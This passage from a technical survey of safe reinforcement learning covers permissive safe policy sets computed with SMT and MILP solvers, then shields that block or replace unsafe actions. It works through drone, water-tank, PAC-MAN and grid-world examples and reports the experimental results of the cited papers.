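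The solver can never set the risk numbers too low. It can set them too high, but that only makes constraint 1 harder to meet. The lowest numbers that satisfy constraints 3 and 4 are the exact worst-case probabilities, so every safe set of this kind passes the test.

An SMT solver stops at the first set that satisfies the constraints, and that set may allow very few actions. The prototype therefore adds actions one by one until no more can be added without violating the constraints. A completely different set might still allow more.

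### Scoring how much a set allows

Dräger and his co-authors had already found a way to search for the best set, in a conference paper of 2014. The full version is by Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*. The designer gives each action a penalty $\psi(s,a)$ for forbidding it, and a program finds the safe set with the lowest total penalty:

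$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{s}\sum_{a} (1-y_{s,a})\,\psi(s,a)$$

Here $y_{s,a}$ is 1 if the set allows the action and 0 if not. This makes the task a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which all the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. The "if" in constraint 4 is not linear, but one can replace the constraint with

$$p_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,p_{s'} - (1-y_{s,a})$$

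If the set allows the action, the last term is zero, so the constraint is unchanged. Otherwise, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the constraint has no effect.

The simplest score adds up the penalties over all states. Dräger and colleagues also offer a dynamic score, which weights each state's penalty by how often a run could reach that state. In one of their models, a controller has to place services on preferred machines in a small computing cloud with a probability of at least 0.9999. The best set has an expected penalty of 0.001, because the restrictions matter only in rare runs.

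Junges and colleagues chose the SMT solver because their method keeps adding constraints, and the solver can handle each new one without starting over. They also found a flaw in scoring sets by the number of allowed actions. A solver can close off a whole region of the model by forbidding the one action that leads there, and then allow every action inside it, since no run will reach it. Such a set has a high score but gives the learner little to explore. The dynamic score doesn't fully solve this, because forbidding one action at the entrance may still carry a smaller penalty than forbidding several inside. A designer who knows which entrances matter can set a high penalty for forbidding those actions.

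The search is much harder than with a threshold of zero, where the running time was proportional to the number of moves in the graph. Dräger and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. They do this by reducing the knapsack problem to the search for the best set. In the knapsack problem, one must choose items with enough total value without exceeding a weight limit. Here, forbidding an action incurs a penalty (the weight) and improves the guarantee (the value).

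In the experiments, solution times depended heavily on the model. With the faster of two commercial solvers, a model of agents forming teams took 3.84 seconds with 96,666 states. A model of an investor in a futures market took 12 seconds with 10,868 states and 209 seconds with twice as many. In the smaller investor model, the program had to rule out only one action to guarantee 90% of the highest possible expected profit.

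Guarantees of the form "at least", such as reaching a goal with a probability of at least 0.9, need additional variables. Suppose an allowed action leaves the robot where it is. For an upper bound on risk, constraint 4 then becomes $p_s \ge p_s$, which is harmless. For a lower bound on success, it would become $x_s \le x_s$, where $x_s$ is the guaranteed probability of success. This holds even for $x_s = 1$, so the solver could certify that a robot that never moves is certain to reach the goal. Dräger and colleagues prevent this by making the solver rank the states so that it must show actual progress towards the goal. The encoding of Junges and colleagues has no such ranking, so a safe set may contain no policy that ever reaches the goal. When they tried to steer the solver towards sets that contain such a policy, it became drastically slower.

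### Sets that allow an action only some of the time

The drone had to give up either a or c, but Dräger and colleagues prove that a set can sometimes allow more if chance determines which actions it offers. Suppose the drone may choose either route at takeoff. In the storm, a coin toss determines whether it may choose between c and d or has to turn back. The worst-case risk in the storm is then $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, and the risk at takeoff is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, which equals the threshold. The drone can now try all four actions, though it can't follow the policy of taking b and always flying on.

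Optimizing the probabilities requires nonlinear constraints, because they multiply two unknowns. Dräger and colleagues therefore approximate the probabilities with multiples of a small fraction such as 1/100. On a model of sensors that have to reach a joint decision, this lowered the penalty from 2 to 0.38 within a five-minute time limit, although the solver couldn't confirm that 0.38 was the lowest possible.

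*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) gives each state a risk number and lets the player take any action, or any random mixture of actions, that doesn't raise the number on average. Setting every number to 1 would permit every policy without guaranteeing anything, so the paper proposes a heuristic for finding numbers that permit many choices and still give a guarantee. For the drone, risk numbers of 0.3 at takeoff and 0.5 in the storm would permit both routes and any policy that flies on through the storm at most half the time.

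In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) let the designer give a range for each probability instead of an exact value. The set must satisfy the requirement for every value in the range. In one example, a robot must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.65. It can take a fast action that succeeds about 78% of the time or a more careful one that it has to use twice. The program allows both actions if each probability may be off by at most 0.05, but only the fast one if the error may be as large as 0.1.

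In four groups of models, their sets retained between 67% and almost 100% of the actions in states where the agent has a choice, while a single policy retained between 24% and 50%. The number of states is a poor predictor of how long it takes to compute a set. One obstacle course with 113,036 states took 3.2 seconds because almost all of its states offer only one action. A vehicle model based on the work of Junges and colleagues, with two or three actions in most states, took 0.6 seconds with 279 states and 43 minutes with 567. Huynh and colleagues also weight all allowed actions equally unless the designer chooses otherwise, so closing off part of the model can raise their score.

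### Learning in one safe set after another

Since a single safe set can miss the cheapest policy, Junges and colleagues go through several. The program starts by assuming that every action costs the lower bound that the designer gave for it. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Compute a safe set and delete all the actions it forbids from the model.
2. Let the agent explore what is left by Q-learning. This gives the cheapest policy in the set and reveals the true cost of each action the agent has taken.
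3. Using the true costs where they are known and the lower bounds elsewhere, compute the lowest expected cost that any policy could have, safe or not.
4. Stop if the best policy so far meets the designer's cost target, or if its cost equals the lower bound from step 3. Otherwise add a constraint that excludes this policy from later sets, and return to step 1.

Step 3 finds the lowest cost that any policy, safe or unsafe, can achieve. This is a lower bound on the cost of every safe policy, so the agent can stop searching if it has matched it.

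In step 2, the Q-table starts with values that are far too optimistic, which makes untried actions look better than they are and leads the agent to try them. The probabilities are known and each action has a fixed cost, so once the agent has tried every allowed action, ordinary computation could find the lowest-cost policy without further driving. Q-learning would be more useful if the costs varied from one attempt to the next.

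The new constraint in step 4 requires the next set to forbid at least one of the excluded policy's choices. How much this restricts the next set depends on which policy is excluded. Suppose the drone's first set allows a, b and d, and the agent finds that a followed by d performs best on the objective. The next set can then allow b, c and d, so two rounds cover all three safe policies. But if b followed by d performs best, the next set can't allow both b and d, and every remaining safe set contains only one policy.

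The agent should also finish a run before it moves to a new set. If the drone took off on route a under the first set and switched to the second in the storm, it could fly on and so follow the one unsafe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise with a shield that grows as the agent acts. Updating the shield in the middle of a run can let an unsafe policy through even if each version is safe, so they update it only between runs. Their method also avoids the NP-hard search for the set with the best score. It starts with only the safest actions and adds choices that the agent has tried to make, as long as the result stays safe.

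Junges and colleagues prove that their loop is sound, meaning that any policy it returns meets the safety threshold, and complete, meaning that it will eventually find a policy that meets both the threshold and the cost target if one exists. It can't miss such a policy, because each safe policy forms a safe set by itself and the solver can always return that set. In the worst case, however, the loop goes through the safe policies one by one, and a model with 100 states and two actions in each has about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies.

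The proof also relies on the learner finding the optimal policy in each set, which Q-learning is sure to do only in the limit. The constraints above also describe only sets of deterministic choices, and a randomized policy can perform better. In the earlier two-route example, the shortcut earned 10 more than the road and failed with probability 0.05. With a threshold of 0.025, the only safe deterministic policy takes the road. An agent that tosses a coin on each trip fails with probability 0.025, which meets the threshold, and earns 5 more on average than one that always takes the road. Junges and colleagues suggest adding a fixed number of random mixtures per state to the search, but this makes the constraints nonlinear.

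### The experiments of 2015

Junges and colleagues tested the loop on three kinds of task. In the first, a robot crosses a room while avoiding the janitor. In the second, a machine such as a sawmill follows a straight line, and running faster makes it more likely to stray too far. In the third, an explorer crosses a grid and must not go too far without getting a message through to its controller. It has two unreliable channels for sending messages, which uses much more energy than moving.

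| Task | States | Threshold | Round | Time so far | Lower bound | Best cost found | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 1 | 813 s | 84 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| | | | 2 | 2,578 s | 84 | 88.6 | |
| Line, smaller | 455 | 0.01 | 1 | 41 s | 715.4 | 717.1 | 716.0 |
| | | | 13 | 306 s | 715.9 | 716.5 | |
| Explorer, smaller | 823 | 0.08 | 1 | 5 s | 0.3 | 113.3 | 54.5 |
| | | | 3 | 105 s | 0.3 | 57.3 | |
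| Explorer, larger | 1,495 | 0.12 | 1 | 15 s | 0.42 | 163.1 | 72.9 |
| | | | 3 | 112 s | 0.42 | 90.1 | |
| | | | 7 | 1,319 s | 0.42 | 78.2 | |

On the janitor task, the loop reached the optimum in the first round, but this could not be verified because the lower bound stayed at 84, the lowest cost of any unsafe policy. The program therefore spent another half hour on a second set, which brought no improvement. On the line task, the first set came within 0.2% of the optimum.

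The first set for the larger explorer led to more than twice the optimal cost. Six more rounds brought the cost to within about 7% of the optimum, but the lower bound stayed at 0.42 because step 3 counts an explorer that sends no messages, which uses hardly any energy but is unsafe. Someone who saw only the two bounds would know that the optimum lies between 0.42 and 78.2, which would not help them decide whether to continue. Junges and colleagues suggest getting a better lower bound by minimising cost and checking safety together.

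The times come from a laptop of that period and cover only computing the safe sets, not learning, so they don't show how many trips across the room a real robot would need.

### A threshold per run adds up over training

The number of runs matters for safety because the threshold applies to each run separately. If an agent fails with probability 0.01 in each of 100 independent runs, the probability of at least one failure is

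$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

With the janitor's threshold of 0.1, the chance of at least one collision could reach 65% after ten runs, and a thousand runs could bring 100 collisions on average. These are the upper limits the guarantee allows, and the policies the agent follows may be safer than the threshold requires. Each further round of the loop also adds runs, so the explorer's later savings came with more chances to fail.

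A designer can limit the risk over the whole of training by dividing it among the runs. A threshold of 0.0001 per run keeps the chance of any failure in 100 runs below 1%, whether or not the runs are independent. The designer must know the number of runs in advance, and the safe set shrinks, sometimes quickly, as the threshold falls. For example, Dräger and colleagues modelled households sharing a small electricity grid and limited the probability that a selfish user breaks the protocol. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the smallest possible penalty from 52 to 186.

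Dividing the risk also fails if some of it is unavoidable. If even the most careful policy collides with the janitor once in a thousand runs, no safe set exists for a threshold of 0.0001, and the robot will probably have at least one collision in its first thousand runs. The designer then has to change the task, for example by keeping the janitor out of the room while the robot learns.

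## Shields: checking each action as the agent takes it

The methods described so far change the learner's task by deleting forbidden actions from its model. A shield leaves the task unchanged and blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent acts. The heavy computation still happens in advance, but it doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so the agent can be a neural network and its developers don't need to know about safety games.

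Shields were first proposed for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to reinforcement learning.

### Building a shield from a rough model

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The agent opens and closes the valve that lets water in. To limit wear, the valve must also keep its position for at least three seconds after each change. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so the agent has to learn from experience which levels save energy.

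The designers supply an abstraction and a safety automaton. The abstraction is a finite model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. For the tank, it specifies that up to 1 litre flows out per second, and that between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. It can leave out the heater and be imprecise about the flow of water, but it has to include everything that could really happen.

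The safety automaton represents the rules. It follows a run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule. The valve rule depends on past steps, so the automaton tracks how long ago the valve last moved.

A program combines the abstraction and the automaton into a safety game, where each state pairs one abstraction state with one automaton state. The game for the tank has 602 states. The program solves it by removing states round by round, as in the drone example, and records which actions keep the agent in the remaining set.

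The resulting shield never lets the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres could flow in while nothing flowed out. At low levels, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. Computing the shield took less than a second. While the agent runs, the shield only has to track the state of the game and look up the allowed actions.

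### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that these shields are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that no run breaks the rules as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, and that the agent always has at least one permitted action. Minimal interference means the shield blocks an action only when it has to.

The proof of minimal interference starts from an action that the shield has blocked. In the game, if the agent took this action, the environment could force a violation using only events that the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP that fits both the abstraction and everything the agent has observed so far, and in which each of these events has a positive probability. In that MDP, the agent might break the rules after taking the action, whatever it did next. The observations don't rule out that this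 is the real MDP, so the shield has to block the action.

The shield therefore interferes as little as the abstraction allows, but this may be far more than the real tank requires. Suppose the pipe never delivers more than 1.5 litres per second. Opening the valve at 94 litres would then be safe, since the level could rise to 98.5 litres at most. The shield still forbids it because the abstraction allows for 2 litres per second. A rougher abstraction is easier to write and quicker to solve, but it makes the shield block more actions.

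It is worse if the abstraction omits something that can happen. Suppose a burst pipe drains five litres in one second. Alshiekh and colleagues only require the shield to work in environments that match the abstraction, so they count any run that departs from it as a win for the agent. The shield then permits every action from that point on. But the departure also shows that the abstraction is wrong, so an engineer could use it to trigger an alarm or an emergency stop.

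### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from for each decision. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces it if it is unsafe.

With a pre-shield, the agent learns in an MDP where some actions are missing. The learning algorithm must therefore accept a different list of actions in each state, usually through a mask that rules out the rest. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that two popular algorithms for neural networks, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning, have versions that do this. A pre-shield can be hard to add to an algorithm that has no such version.

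A post-shield works with any algorithm and with an already trained policy. Alshiekh and colleagues tried one on the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to pick up divers and surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent received only screen images, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. The shield made the submarine surface in time and stopped it from surfacing too early without any divers. The agent's scores were about the same as without the shield, and it never broke either rule.

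A post-shield may choose a poor replacement for an unsafe action, because the basic version substitutes an arbitrary safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. If the list includes every action, the shield takes the same action that the agent would have ranked highest under a pre-shield.

Q-learning still converges with either kind of shield, provided that the shield and the environment together form an MDP. This requires the shield to choose replacements by a fixed rule or with fixed probabilities, and the agent to see the shield's state. For example, when the tank holds 50 litres, whether the shield lets the agent close the valve depends on how long the valve has been open. An agent that saw only the water level would see the same action have different effects for no visible reason. For simple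 rules such as "never collide", the agent's own state already contains this information.

### What the learner records when the shield overrules it

When a post-shield replaces an action, the learner has a proposed action, an executed action and one reward, and how it records them affects what it learns.

Suppose the drone on its launch pad proposes to fly high, but the shield makes it fly low, which has a true value of 5.

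If the learner updates only the executed action, the entry for flying low moves towards 5 and the entry for flying high never changes. This works well if the entry for flying high started at 0, because the drone soon prefers to fly low. But if it started at 10, as with the optimistic starting values that Junges and colleagues used, the drone never stops proposing to fly high. The shield's replacement rule then determines what the drone does, except when the drone explores.

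If the learner also credits the reward to the proposed action, the entries for flying high and flying low both move towards 5, so it learns to value the two actions equally. This does no harm while the shield is running, because the shield replaces flying high with flying low. Without the shield, the drone might fly high and end up in the canyon.

The learner can instead penalize the proposed action and assign the real reward to the executed one. The drone then learns, without ever crashing, to stop proposing high flights. In a Q-table, the penalty lowers only the entry for an action the drone can't take anyway, so it shouldn't change which safe policy is best. In a neural network, lowering one estimate also shifts the estimates for similar situations, so the agent may also learn to avoid safe actions.

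In a careless implementation, the software hides the replacement from the learner and credits the reward only to the proposed action. A Q-table can still converge, because proposing a high flight in the shielded environment leads to a low one. But the drone has to learn the value of the same low flight twice, once for each proposal. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a post-shield can disrupt the link between actions and rewards, and recommend assigning the reward to the executed action.

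Alshiekh and colleagues compared some of these options on a 15-by-9 grid, where a robot had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting the walls or another robot that circled the centre. The robot learned by tabular Q-learning, and the shield took 0.6 seconds to compute. At each step the agent proposed a ranked list of either one or three actions, and the learner either penalised overruled actions or gave them the reward of the executed one. Only the agent with three actions per list and no penalties found the best path. A longer list speeds up learning because the agent can update up to four Q-values in one step, three for rejected proposals and one for the executed action.

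Penalties did less harm on a second, 9-by-9 grid, where the robot also had to avoid standing on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. There, an agent with a shield, three entries and penalties reached the highest reward, while an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions did not. Two small grids are weak evidence for choosing between the options, especially since a table-based learner should find the best path under any of them with enough training.

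Under all of these options, the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even penalties don't guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions.

### How a shield differs from a restricted set of policies

If a pre-shield with a threshold of zero is built from the same model as the maximally permissive policy that Wen and colleagues computed, it lists exactly the actions that policy allows in each state. An agent that learns with either one therefore chooses among the same policies. In practice, the two methods differ first in when they check actions.

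A shield checks the agent at every step, so it needs working sensors and an up-to-date record of the state for as long as the agent operates. Wen and colleagues instead delete the forbidden actions once, after which the agent needs no checking.

After learning in the smaller game, a designer can store one action per state and discard the lists of allowed actions. The stored policy is safe without them if the model is right. The same works for a table learned with a pre-shield. It usually doesn't work for a neural network, which scores every action, including forbidden ones it never tried. Without the shield, one of these may have the highest score. The designer therefore has to keep the shield with the network, and a fault in the shield leaves the agent without protection.

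A shield can protect a policy that someone else trained for another purpose, even if nobody understands how the policy works. Deleting unsafe actions before training can't help with a policy that has already been trained.

Alshiekh and colleagues name two further advantages of shields over the methods of Wen and colleagues and Junges and colleagues. The computation needed for a shield depends only on the rules and the abstraction, while the earlier methods work on the whole task. They also say that the method of Wen and colleagues doesn't work with function approximation, which means estimating values with a formula or a neural network instead of a table. These differences are partly in how the methods are implemented, because a designer could compute the allowed actions on an abstraction and give them to a neural network as a mask, though the result would be a pre-shield.

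The guarantees also differ when the threshold is above zero, because a shield that checks each action separately can allow combinations of actions that the safe sets of Junges and colleagues exclude.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, designed a shield for tasks in which some risk is unavoidable. It first computes the risk of each action: the probability of reaching a bad state after taking the action, if the agent then behaves as safely as possible. It allows an action if its risk isn't too much higher than that of the safest action in the same state:

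$$\text{Allowed}(s) = \{\, a : \delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \text{risk}(s,a') \,\}$$

The parameter $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it allows everything. At 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent has at least one action available however dangerous its situation.

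This shield, called a δ-shield, doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. In the storm example, the lower risk is two thirds of the higher one at both decisions (0.4 against 0.6 in the storm, and 0.16 against 0.24 at takeoff). A δ of two thirds or less therefore allows all four actions, including the combination that crashes with probability 0.36. Any higher δ allows only route b and turning back, a combination that crashes with probability 0.16. No value of δ gives the drone either of the two permissive policies that fit the threshold of 0.3.

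The rule is also strictest when the safest action carries the least risk. If that action carries no risk, any δ above zero forbids every action with even a tiny risk. If it fails half the time, a δ of 0.5 allows every action, including one that is certain to fail.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes, so the shield's risk calculations are only as accurate as these estimates. The shield's model left out the dots, which don't affect safety. This reduced the classic maze from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$. That was still too many to handle at once, so the program looked only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately and ignored ghosts too far away to reach the player.

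The agent trained with Q-learning for 300 games. It gained 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 per step and 500 if a ghost caught it.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without / with shield | Share of games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 s | −359.6 / 535.3 | 0.04 / 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 s | −195.6 / 253.9 | 0.04 / 0.40 |
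| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 s | −220.8 / −40.5 | 0.01 / 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 s | −129.3 / 339.9 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but ghosts still caught the agent. A game ends only when the player clears the maze or a ghost catches it, so every game the shielded agent lost ended in capture. This happened in 16% of its games with one ghost and in practically all of its games in the largest maze. It still scored higher there than the unshielded agent because it survived long enough to collect more dots. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield with a ten-step horizon can't stop several ghosts from surrounding the player. They also loosened the shield whenever the agent stopped making progress, which may have contributed to the losses.

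In a second test, a forklift fetched packages in a warehouse with other forklifts. Shielding only the eight crossings closest to the exit, where traffic was heaviest, raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%. Shielding more crossings made little further difference. A designer can sometimes save computation by shielding only the most dangerous places.

### A fixed limit on each action

A shield can also compare each action's risk with a fixed threshold. Koenighofer and colleagues use an example with two actions, A and B, and a limit of 0.1 on the probability of failure within four steps. Suppose, for illustration, that A never fails and B fails with probability 0.08 each time. Taking B once stays within the limit, but taking it twice exceeds it, because the probability of failure rises to about 0.15.

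Koenighofer and colleagues let the shield allow B at the second step even if the agent took B at the first, because the agent can still stay within the limit from then on by choosing A. They object that permissive policies restrict the agent because of past risks even when nothing went wrong, and they find such policies conservative and hard to compute. But they acknowledge that their own rule has a drawback, since it allows B at every step. Four Bs in a row fail with probability 0.28, almost three times the limit.

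Their argument makes sense for an agent that has just survived a risk and is deciding what to do next, but it doesn't help a designer who has promised that at most one run in ten will fail. A permissive policy without memory would meet that limit by allowing B at only one of the four steps, chosen in advance.

Jansen and colleagues considered a stricter test that blocks an action if the agent's later choices could make the failure probability too high. In this example, it would block even A at the first step, because the agent could then take B three times and fail with probability 0.22. The agent would have no allowed action, although several safe policies exist. Some shields, including the one in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keep the failure probability of the whole run below a proven bound.

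With a fixed threshold, bad luck can also take the agent to a state where every action's risk exceeds the threshold, as the storm did when the threshold was 0.3. The designer needs to provide a fallback for such states, such as landing at once or taking the least risky action.

Koenighofer and colleagues show how the threshold affects rewards in a small simulation. A drone has to deliver a package past some buildings, and in each cell there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes it off course. They trained the drone without a shield and with shields using thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over the next 20 steps. The unshielded drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around and earned less reward. The two thresholds above zero led to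 faster learning and higher rewards than no shield, since the drone wasted less time on crashes.

Koenighofer and colleagues caution that a shield can also slow learning. An agent sometimes learns something useful about its task from unsafe states, and a strict shield may keep it from exploring enough to find the best policy.

### What it costs to run a shield

Looking up an action in a table takes almost no time, but a table needs a finite list of states. For continuous inputs such as distances and speeds, the shield may have to solve a logical problem at every step. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir et al., 2024) measured how much this slows an agent down.

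Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 neural networks on each of two navigation tasks and kept the five best for each. In the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verification program, which checks a network for every possible input, found that each would collide in some situations. A shield prevented all the collisions and changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but it made the computation 31 to 40 times slower. On the other task, Mapless Navigation, it made the computation 4.4 to 4.8 times slower. These figures depend on the shield's complexity, and theirs used 1,000 logical formulas for each task.

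To save computing time, Corsi and colleagues switch the shield off wherever the network is provably safe by itself. A fast program first samples the possible inputs and divides them into regions that seem safe and regions that contain errors. The verification program then checks the regions that seem safe. In Particle World, this left about 60,000 small unsafe regions, and searching through them at every step would have taken too long, so they merged them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions include some safe inputs, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

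In Particle World, the shield was then active for 29% to 45% of the steps, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 22. In Mapless Navigation, the slowdown fell to a factor of 1.5 to 3.6. But Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verification for Mapless Navigation to save time, so the guarantee there is based on sampling and is only probabilistic.

Verifying each network in Particle World took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours on a computer cluster. Each proof applies to only one network, and further training would change the network and require a new proof. The method therefore suits a finished policy better than an agent that is still learning.

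### Tools for building shields

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) argue that few researchers use shields because shields are hard to connect to ordinary learning software. Their program, Tempest, computes shields for probabilistic models, but users had to read its output files and write the connecting code themselves. The new library, TempestPy, handles both tasks in Python, which most of these researchers use.

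The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety rule and a threshold. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then adds a pre-shield or a post-shield to the learning environment. The user normally also has to write a function that maps the agent's observations to states of the model. If this function is wrong, the shield looks up the wrong state and may allow a dangerous action.

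The model is still the hardest part. To provide examples, Pranger and Könighofer added slippery floors and moving opponents to MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds. The software writes the model for these grids automatically, so the model matches the environment.

Pranger and Könighofer used PPO to train an agent to cross a slippery cliff beside lava, with five training runs for each setting. The agent had a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south, depending on the tilt of the tile. It received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, which apply to each action rather than to a whole crossing, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling throughout training.

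The second experiment used a threshold of zero. An opponent patrolled the grid, and the agent lost 1 point of reward if the opponent caught it and 0.01 for every step. The shield treated the opponent as hostile, although the opponent followed a fixed route. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably, and its rewards stayed low.

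These environments have to be small for now because Tempest stores every state of the model separately. Koenighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, citing Jansen and colleagues, who looked only a few steps ahead and split the problem into parts. Pranger and Könighofer plan to store the states more compactly and to generate models automatically for other software, including a robotics simulator.

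## Shields that bound the probability of failure

A δ-shield compares the actions within one state, so it can't guarantee that at most one run in ten will fail. Heck and colleagues study what shields with memory can guarantee about whole runs. At each decision, their shields receive a record of the run so far and the agent's proposal, which can be a single action or a probability for each action. The shield either accepts the proposal or replaces it with the actions in that state that minimize the probability of ever failing.

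Ideally, such a shield would be safe for any agent and maximally permissive. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues have both properties when the threshold is zero. For thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues prove with a five-state model that no shield can always have both.

### Two branches and one threshold

The example starts with a chance event that sends the agent to a left or a right branch with probability 0.5 each. In each branch the agent has a safe action, which never leads to failure, and a fatal action, which always does. The threshold is 0.5.

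| Action in the left branch | Action in the right branch | Probability of failure | Within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| fatal | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose the agent is in the left branch and proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks that action, it interferes with the policy in the second row, which is safe. A maximally permissive shield therefore has to allow the action, and by the same argument it has to allow the fatal action in the right branch. But then the shield doesn't change the actions of an agent that takes the fatal action in both branches. That agent fails in every run, so the shield isn't safe.

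The threshold applies to all the runs a policy could produce, weighted by probability, but a shield has a record of only one. Whether the fatal action is acceptable on the left depends on what the agent would have done on the right, which the record of a run that went left doesn't show. Memory was enough in the earlier storm example because the drone chose its route before the storm in the same run.

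Heck and colleagues define a shield as independent of the agent's policy, so it can protect any agent, including one that is still learning. A program that could read the whole policy could instead calculate the policy's risk and allow it if the risk was low enough.

Changing the first chance event adapts the example to other thresholds. For a threshold of 0.1, 5% of runs could fail immediately, 85% could end safely, and 5% could go to each branch. An agent that takes the fatal action in one branch then fails with probability 0.1, and an agent that takes it in both fails with probability 0.15.

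### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues describe two shields that each preserve one of the two properties. Both keep a running total of how the agent's choices have affected its risk, but they differ in their assumptions about the branches the run did not take.

Let $V_{\min}(s)$ and $V_{\max}(s)$ be the lowest and highest probabilities of failure that any policy could have from state $s$. Let $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ be the probability of failure if the agent makes the choice $d$ in $s$ and then behaves as safely as possible, and let $Q_{\max}(s,d)$ be the same if it then behaves as dangerously as possible. For a run through the states $s_0, \dots, s_t$ with the choices $d_0, \dots, d_t$, the last of which is the current proposal, the two totals are

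$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr{}_k \,\bigl[\,Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\,\bigr]$$

$$\text{incurred safety} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr{}_k \,\bigl[\,V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k,d_k)\,\bigr]$$

where $\Pr_k$ is the probability that a run begins with the same first $k$ steps. The first total measures how much risk the agent has added compared with the safest policy. The second measures how much it has removed compared with the most dangerous one. The factor $\Pr_k$ is there because a reckless choice in a situation that rarely arises adds little to the risk of the policy as a whole.

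The optimistic shield allows a proposal as long as the incurred risk is at most $\lambda - V_{\min}(s_0)$, where $\lambda$ is the threshold. This assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible wherever the run did not go. The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as unsafely as possible there, so it allows a proposal only if the incurred safety is at least $V_{\max}(s_0) - \lambda$.

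One of their examples works like a drone flight past three bridges. Flying under a bridge ends in a crash with probability 0.1. The drone can avoid this risk at the first two bridges by flying over them, but it has to fly under the third. The probability of a crash is therefore at least 0.1 and at most $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$. The threshold is 0.2, and the drone proposes to toss a coin at the first bridge to decide whether to fly under or over it.

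For the optimistic shield, suppose the drone flies as safely as possible after the first bridge. Its probability of crashing is then 0.19 if it flew under that bridge and 0.1 if it flew over, so the coin toss gives 0.145. The incurred risk is $0.145 - 0.1 = 0.045$, which is within the shield's budget of $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, so the shield allows the toss.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the drone flies under every bridge after the first. The drone then crashes with probability 0.271 if it flies under the first bridge, 0.19 if it flies over, and 0.2305 if it tosses a coin. The coin toss has an incurred safety of $0.271 - 0.2305 = 0.0405$, but the shield requires $0.271 - 0.2 = 0.071$, so it blocks the toss and makes the drone fly over. That raises the incurred safety to 0.081, and the shield then allows any choice at the second bridge.

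The optimistic shield fails if the drone tosses the coin at the first bridge and always flies under the second. The incurred risk rises to 0.0855 on runs where the drone flew under the first bridge and survived, and to 0.09 on runs where it flew over. Both are within the budget of 0.1, so the shield never interferes, yet the policy crashes with probability 0.2305. Each run's total leaves out the extra risk that the drone takes at the second bridge on the other kind of run. Without the coin toss, the drone could reach the second bridge in only one way, and the total would be complete.

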